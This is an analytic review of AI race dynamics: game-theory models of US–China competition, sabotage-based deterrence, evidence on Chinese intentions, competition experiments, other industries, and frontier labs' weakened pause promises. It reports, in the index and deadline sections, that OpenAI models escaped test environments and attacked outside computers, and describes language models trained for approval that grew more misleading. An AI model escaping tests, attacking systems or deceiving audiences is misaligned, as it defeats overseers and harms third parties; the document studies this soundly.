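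In the two-country example, Tan's assumption is equivalent to keeping the probability of disaster at q no matter how many countries race. A country facing a racing rival then expects −1,000q if it holds back and 50 − 1,000q if it joins in. Joining is better however large q is, so the 10% threshold disappears. The 5% threshold remains because it applies when the rival holds back, a case Tan's model leaves out.

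Tan defends the omission by arguing that the race has already begun and each side should expect the other to accelerate. In a RAND model that Tan discusses, by contrast, states choose before the race starts, and they can cooperate stably if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from being first. Tan's result is most convincing for the last days before a deployment that nobody can stop. Years earlier, both states could still wait, and if safety improves with research time, as Tan assumes, waiting would make both safer.

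The models also differ on how a serious but survivable accident would affect the race. Tan expects that it would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the other model, it could lead to a pause if it convinced governments that losing control would be worse than they had thought.

Tan would change the payoffs instead of relying on fear. One method is to make each state pay a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay. It is also hard to see who would hold the deposits of two superpowers. The other method is to share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the rival 48% of the prize would stop either state from deploying until the expected gains exceeded the two countries' combined losses. In the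 two-country example, if the winner had to hand over half of its 100, holding back would be the best choice at any level of danger.

Tan thinks inspections would calm a race early on, when they could show that a rival was years from success. Near the end they could have the opposite effect, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore wants the two countries to combine inspections with sharing.

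### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

The case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race self-defeating. A government that knew about the advantage would have good reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished. The advantage would also require AI capabilities to improve too quickly for other states to keep up, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its American owners would give them the same advantage over other Americans, which they could use to stage a coup. Winning the race might therefore end the democracy the United States was trying to protect.

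Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma by assigning each state a value of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those values, a state should hold back if it sees a more than 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

They also describe a case where a government would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, with results it considers equally bad. Racing then looks less risky, and an agreement would change the decision only if it cut the risk from China to below 10%.

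Katzke and Futerman's optimism about such an agreement depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the economy does not depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control to fail for AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from most civilian work and would not yet be part of the economy. This is the weakest part of their argument, because frontier developers sell the same general models that might lead to superintelligence.

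Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question how much a country would gain by winning the race. A small lead might not be enough to dominate a nuclear power, and a large one would be hard to keep. They note that experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A rival could therefore steal a model's weights, or sabotage the project if it saw it was about to lose the race. Recursive self-improvement might create a large lead quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage.

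They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then change the values as their argument proceeds:

1. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers.
2. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring dominance.
3. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the dangers further.

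The result is a trust dilemma. The numbers are meant only as a ranking, but that ranking depends on the third change. Without it, racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint, so a state has no positive reason to keep a limit.

A determined rival is also a problem for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because by their own figures a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They reply that no state can be certain of this, and that a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a race as inevitable, but it does not help a government that has good evidence of a secret project.

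*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of the technology. Unlike missiles, which satellites can count, AI capability cannot be measured reliably, so two governments might each believe they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. However, Rendall and colleagues doubt that fear of superintelligence alone would make either country attack the other, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's warning about war. It also weakens the case for racing, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence will not race to build it.

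Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead so that it could later give up part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes that China would not attack before America had won, and that the US government would give up some of its lead. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with an administration that wants to preserve American leadership by avoiding guardrails.

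They propose that countries share what they learn about making AI safe, even without a treaty. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing helps if it makes the danger very small, but a partial improvement could backfire. In the two-country example, countries that trust each other get 50 each when q is 7%. If shared research cut q to 4%, racing would become the better choice whatever the rival did, and each could expect −10. Gan's companies likewise sped up when safety research became more productive. Safety research is therefore a poor substitute for a limit, although it would make a race less deadly if one happened.

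These arguments come from a small group of researchers. Dung co-wrote the last two papers and is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the papers' agreement that restraint can benefit a country is weaker evidence than the same number of independent papers would be.

### Could threats replace trust?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish such projects from consumer AI services, so companies could in principle keep competing for customers.

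The threat of sabotage could deter a country from racing even when the countries don't trust each other. In the example with q = 2%, racing alone is worth 80. Suppose that sabotage puts both countries back to sharing and does 30 worth of damage to the racing country, which leaves it with 20. If sabotage succeeds half the time, racing alone is worth 50 on average, no more than holding back. This calculation leaves out the chance that the sabotage starts a war.

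The main objection to deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects is that it could lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much harder to hack as companies use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might bomb the wrong data centre after misjudging where its rival was training a model. They also think threats would only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let states build it without enormous data centres. They still do not reject deterrence, since a race might also lead to nuclear war and the delay would give researchers time.

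Sabotage also has to come at the right moment. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that states must be able to detect some level of progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Among other things, they doubt whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart.

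AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that fully autonomous AI research is the most plausible route to such a lead. This makes sense because a few months could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself. But governments would have no clear moment to act, because AI is taking over research gradually, as Anthropic's estimates for Claude suggest. A government that relied on deterrence would have to decide how much of the research AI must be doing to justify an attack, and its rival would have to know that threshold in advance.

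### Is China racing for superintelligence?

American officials need to know what China is trying to do, whether they rely on trust or threats. China could be racing for superintelligence or mainly trying to spread useful AI through its economy and armed forces. In the two-country example with q = 7%, the American government would race if it saw a 30% chance of Chinese restraint and hold back if it saw a 50% chance.

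Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supported the view that it was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. A state that expected AGI to bring dominance would probably not give its best models away. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear to be racing. This fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI.

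The best evidence on the other side is an announcement by Alibaba. In the autumn of 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the announcement to argue against a moratorium that only the United States would observe. The announcement shows that a major Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, or at least wants investors to think so, but not that the Chinese state has organised a race. Meta's choice of name for its AI division is similarly weak evidence of the US government's intentions.

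Low state investment is also weaker evidence against a race than it first appears. In the United States, private companies are doing most of the racing, so looking for a government project would miss much of it. The same could happen in China. Chinese companies may also be concentrating on cheap and useful products because they lack the chips for anything more ambitious. If so, China's priorities could change as its chip supply improved.

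The evidence therefore suggests that China is mainly pursuing wide use of AI, while some of its companies have larger ambitions. That makes a limit more attractive to Beijing than it would be to a government already committed to superintelligence. But it is unclear whether China would keep to a limit if it later came close to winning the race.

### Who promoted the race story?

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

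American AI companies would gain from a government that believes in the race, because it has a reason to relax rules, approve data centres and restrict foreign competitors. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and slow the country's geopolitical rivals.

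A financial motive does not make the story false, though, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of its promoters probably believe it. The story also came from outside the companies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The companies have not always used the story to demand more speed. Amodei warned of Chinese dominance in an essay that also called for slower development.

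The story of a race could also become self-fulfilling. Chinese officials can read the commission's recommendation, the US government's 2025 AI plan, with "Winning the Race" in its title, and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They might reasonably conclude that the United States will not hold back, and start racing for that reason alone. The earliest signs would probably be large state spending on a few frontier projects, limits on where researchers may work, and an end to the release of China's best models, none of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could yet find in 2025.

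## What do experiments and other industries show about competition and safety?

In models of racing companies and countries, competitors weigh the danger against the prize, but real people may behave differently. Researchers have watched people and language models compete in artificial settings, and economists have measured how competition affected quality in science, aviation and hospitals. None of this evidence concerns superintelligence, but it gives some idea of when competition makes products safer and when it makes them more dangerous.

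### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each play a company developing a technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

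Unsafe development also paid better in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. But most of the money came from winning, which was worth 100 points (£2), or 50 each for a tie. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

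The table applies these rules to a nine-round race, the expected length, and gives a player's average earnings in points.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, two players who both play Unsafe do much worse than two who both play Safe. But a player whose rival plays Safe needs to play Unsafe in only one round to win. Winning this way raises that player's earnings by at least two-thirds and leaves the rival with about 9 points.

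Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. A group added later, with a 10% maximum, chose it 64% of the time, so making the race nine times as dangerous reduced unsafe choices by only about eight percentage points. The researchers also expected each person's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, to predict their choices. The gambles ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and people's picks did not predict how they raced.

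The rival's last move mattered much more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Falling behind had a smaller and less certain effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds. The evidence that people match a reckless rival is therefore stronger than the evidence for the effect in the paper's title.

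Fernández Domingos and Han call both results exploratory, because they looked for them after their predictions had failed. They do not claim that one player's choice caused the other's. In the regression they had planned, the rival's last move had a weaker effect that narrowly missed significance. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played alone.

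Players in the experiment also risked harm only to themselves. A player who was losing had nothing to fear from a setback, and that alone could have made them more willing to gamble. In a race to superintelligence, a disaster caused by the winner would harm the loser too.

### When the danger falls on other people

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, everybody can lose if one team's AI turns out to be unsafe. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policies and decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams can act in secret. When a team deploys one of the most advanced kinds of AI in the game, including AGI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

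In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Company teams urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it in their own research. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI together. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first.

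Some games ended well. Results were often better when players paused before reaching AGI, and in almost every game at least one team argued for safety. Players were thus sometimes willing to stop early, but never at the last moment. This fits Tan's model, in which restraint stops making sense once a rival is about to deploy, and it supports setting limits that take effect well before anyone is close to finishing.

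The games are weak evidence. The facilitators who wrote the paper also designed the game and judged the players' moves. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the games and give no counts for most patterns. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so their portrayal of China as at least as careful as the United States is weak evidence of how China's government would behave. They also had much less at stake than real leaders would. However, many players knew a lot about the dangers of AI and still raced in a game that rewarded racing.

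In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition between language models, where the harm would fall on the audience. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose their favorite. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In one of their two methods, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. The table shows how often each problem occurred before and after training with that method.

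| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statement is populist | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Post encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

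Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

However, most of the increases were small, and it is debatable whether populism counts as a safety problem. Success and dishonesty also did not always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in misrepresentation, but the figures come from different training methods.

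During training, each model competed only with its own drafts. A company with no rivals could get the same result by training a model to please its customers. The underlying problem was that the customers couldn't check the pitches they judged. One trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

### Scientists in a hurry and airlines short of money

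Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how close their rivals are.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Teams finished the structures of these more promising proteins more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

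Hill and Stein found that accounting for proteins' complexity made little difference to the link between a protein's importance and poor quality, which suggests the link doesn't arise just because important proteins are harder to work on. They also looked at researchers whom the US government funds to map a wide variety of proteins. These researchers publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with over 80% for everyone else, so they have less reason to rush. The link was weaker in their work, which is good evidence that competition was at least part of the cause.

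Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment, which cost about $100,000 per structure. In the published version, Hill and Stein (2025) estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits and accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had a 7.4% lower accident rate the following year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The main estimate fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so the result does not simply reflect some airlines having managers who are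 good at both profits and safety.

The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and there was no clear link among the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow in bad years, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely, but cannot tell which explanation is right.

Rose measured profits, so these results apply to competition only where it reduces profits. A more direct test came in 1978, when the US government deregulated airline fares and routes but the FAA continued to regulate safety. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reported that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 a year after it. Aircraft were improving throughout, so the fall does not show that competition made flying safer. But if competition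 did any harm, it was too small to reverse the trend.

### Hospitals with fixed prices

The English National Health Service (NHS) started offering patients a choice of five hospitals in 2006. It also paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, whereas local health agencies had previously bargained with them over prices and quantities, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*. Hospitals could now compete for patients on quality but not on price.

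Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, studied 162 hospitals before and after the change. Where hospitals had more scope to compete, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, found that deaths from heart attacks also fell faster in more competitive areas.

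Heart attacks are an odd test of patient choice, because an ambulance usually takes the patient to a nearby hospital. Competition could have saved those patients only by improving hospitals in general. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) re-examined the patient choice reform using records of nearly 600,000 emergency patients and found uneven effects.

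The evidence is easier to interpret for planned operations. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* describes a study of heart bypass surgery, in which patients responded more to differences in quality once they could choose their hospital. This gave hospitals a stronger reason to improve, and fewer patients died.

### Why the results differ

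The table compares these industries with a catastrophe caused by AI.

| | Could buyers judge quality or safety? | Who bore the loss? | What did the rules fix for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, but scientists got more credit for being first | Later researchers | Nothing that limited haste |
| US airlines | Partly | Passengers, crew and the airline | Minimum safety standards |
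| English hospitals | Better than before 2006 | Patients, and hospitals that lost them | Prices |
| AI catastrophe | Hardly at all | Everyone | Testing and disclosure in some places, but no cap on capability |

Making quality visible is not enough to make competitors prioritize it. Anyone can look up the quality scores in the Protein Data Bank, but a scientist who does careful work and publishes second still loses most of the credit. The English reform worked better because prices were fixed, so hospitals could not compete on price instead of quality. If they had been free to undercut one another, some might have saved money in ways that patients would not notice.

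Airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Passengers, employees and insurers try to judge how safe an airline is and can penalise one that neglects safety. But they know less about its maintenance than its managers do, so a struggling airline may be able to spend less on safety for a while before they notice. The FAA's standards limit how far it can cut back.

Competition therefore tends to improve safety when customers can tell which products are safer and companies can't gain more by sacrificing safety. A minimum standard for all companies protects people when either condition isn't met.

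### How much of this applies to AI?

AI resembles the hospitals when it comes to everyday failures, because customers notice these failures and can switch suppliers. The results for catastrophes are much less encouraging.

Buyers could not learn from experience which developer was most likely to let a superintelligence escape. Rose's sample contained roughly 980 accidents, barely enough to detect a link between profits and safety, and no one could compile such a record for escaped superintelligences. In structural biology, a later team can repair the damage when the first team has rushed, but that would not be possible after a superintelligence escaped. The incentives in structural biology are still uncomfortably similar to those in AI, because rivals work partly in secret and rush most on the most valuable projects.

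Near misses are more informative than accidents. Rose also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in serious injury or major damage. They were almost 30 times as common as accidents, and at small and medium-sized airlines they were much more clearly linked to low profits than accidents were. The AI equivalent would be something like a model that breaks out of a test without doing much harm. But Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. Customers who chose an AI developer by its number of reported incidents might therefore punish the most honest one, so they would need outside inspectors to count the incidents.

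The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests another use for inspectors. If people tend to match a reckless rival, a company that wrongly suspects its competitors of cutting corners may start cutting them too. Inspectors could correct that mistake. But they could also confirm a true suspicion, and then the same tendency would make matters worse. Players in the experiment saw every move their rivals made and still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

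The airlines and hospitals are the most useful comparisons for judging whether the two races can be separated. After 1978, US airlines competed more freely on fares and routes while the FAA held them all to safety standards. English hospitals competed for patients but not on price. In both cases, a government removed one kind of competition and left the rest. A common limit on how fast or how far AI may advance would do something similar, and companies could still compete on price, reliability and service.

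However, each of those governments was regulating organisations in its own country. The FAA could also base its standards on what had tended to go wrong in a long record of crashes. An AI regulator would have to set its limit before the first catastrophe, using near misses and tests on models much weaker than the ones it was worried about.

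## What has competition done to safety work inside AI companies?

The companies' record since 2023 is the closest thing to a direct test of how competition affects safety effort, because no government has capped how fast AI may advance. The leading companies have published more safety research and written longer safety policies, but most have also withdrawn promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. Competition is only one of several reasons they have given for withdrawing those promises.

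### What companies disclose about safety effort

The best measure would be the share of compute that goes to safety research, but frontier developers don't publish it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he didn't give a number.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Commercial work probably took priority over the team for chips, though the company's leaders had also fallen out with one another by then.

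Figures on safety staff are almost as scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked nine companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety. Five returned the survey, and only China's Z.ai gave a figure. It reported "10+" people, whose job is to make current products safe. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their safety teams but not their sizes.

Grants to outsiders are easier to find, and most are small. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research. That is 0.025% of the $30 billion it was reportedly seeking from investors that September. Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5–15 million a year. But OpenAI's charitable foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within twelve months, partly on making society more resilient to AI.

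The index also counts each company's publications on technical safety work that could help avert large-scale harm.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral published nothing that qualified. The top three companies published 22 papers in 2023 and 38 in 2025, and were on course for about 48 in 2026. Competition has therefore not stopped them from publishing safety research. But the companies grew much faster than their output of safety papers, so the share of their work that goes into published safety research has probably fallen. A count of papers also treats a minor result and a major one alike, and misses whatever a company keeps to itself.

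### How outside reviewers rate the companies

Seven outside experts graded the companies for the index in June 2026, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none had published a plan that set a numerical limit on the risk of losing control.

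All nine companies compete to sell advanced AI, yet their grades range from C+ to F. Competition may lower standards at all of them, but the range shows that a company's own choices matter too.

The grades are only a rough guide to safety. Reviewers relied mostly on public documents and the companies' own answers, so a careful company that published little would score badly. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, which is another reason for caution, although it left the grading to the panel. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment on evidence collected up to 3 June, but that summer its models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

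### How promises to pause weakened

Starting in 2023, several companies promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe enough. Four of them have since weakened those promises, according to the index.

| Company | Earlier promise | What replaced it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Would put work on hold if safeguards were not ready | "May" put work on hold, then no promise | February and September 2025 |
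| OpenAI | Would deploy only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | Will delay if it has a significant lead, or if its rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched | February 2026 |
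| Meta | Would stop development at the critical level of risk | Will develop with mitigations | April 2026 |

OpenAI's clause refers directly to competitors. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also retained a promise to halt development of any model that reached its highest risk category until it had specified adequate safeguards. The clause therefore left the company's limits in place but gave the least careful developer some influence over them.

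Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 was the first of its kind. The policy set required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It split the safeguards into those Anthropic would adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by governments moved to the second group.

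Competition was Anthropic's main official reason for giving up the promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet the company conceded in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected competition to force it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

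Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- **Measurement.** The company could not tell whether some models had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
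- **Politics.** Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, so Anthropic could not count on a law to bind its rivals.
- **Feasibility.** RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need government help.

Even a company without rivals would have faced the first and third problems, but it could have waited for better tests or better security if it accepted later revenue. With rivals close behind, waiting also meant losing customers and influence, so companies had to give up much more to solve ordinary technical problems honestly. A law that bound every company would have prevented most of those extra losses, which is why the political explanation is hard to separate from the competitive one.

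Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. In Gan's model, which assumes identical companies, one company's slowdown lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. If the company that slows down is much safer than the others, the harm from its falling behind could outweigh the benefit of its slowing down. But nobody outside the companies can measure with confidence how much safer one is than another.

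The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that it always had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They consider three options the company had once it doubted that it would really pause:

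1. Keep the promise and fall behind.
2. Keep it and use the escape clause, which would reward the company for arguing that its own models added little to the danger.
3. Drop it, explain why and disclose more.

They prefer the third, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic also began to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. The report covers models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise thought breaking the commitment openly was more honest than breaking it quietly later, but concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

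This argument leaves out the value of a pause as a signal. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, a company that stopped selling its best model would show governments that it took the danger seriously, and might prompt them to restrict its rivals. A report that describes a high risk and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

Anthropic's new policy contains two promises to delay highly capable models. One applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That condition is hard to meet when the top two companies are a few points apart in public rankings. The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were as good, but the promise would not apply if even one of those competitors could not make that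 case. Eight months after the change, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the old policy, it would have been close to having to prove its safeguards were adequate, pause or use the escape clause.

One of the index's reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining safety policies "across the board". The dates only partly support this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their promises before Anthropic did. Meta weakened its promises six weeks after Anthropic, but that is too little evidence that one change caused the other.

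### Testing to a deadline

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities took two months to find. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

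Both explanations may be true. Software can run thousands of questions overnight, but it doesn't speed up the work of an expert who needs weeks to learn what a new model can do. In the index's survey, two companies answered a question about the longest access they had given outside testers before a release. Both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, more than three. OpenAI also said that outside testers finished only after many of its own teams had begun using the model. That order matters if the danger is that a model misbehaves inside the company.

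The clearest evidence that a deadline overrode a safety concern came in September 2026. Months before OpenAI's models attacked outside systems, two employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the New York Times report in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

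Reporters saw the emails, so the account doesn't rest only on the employees' memory, but it doesn't establish whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attacks. A release date also doesn't prove competition, since a monopolist has budgets and deadlines too. But with rivals so close, OpenAI could lose customers if it delayed by weeks.

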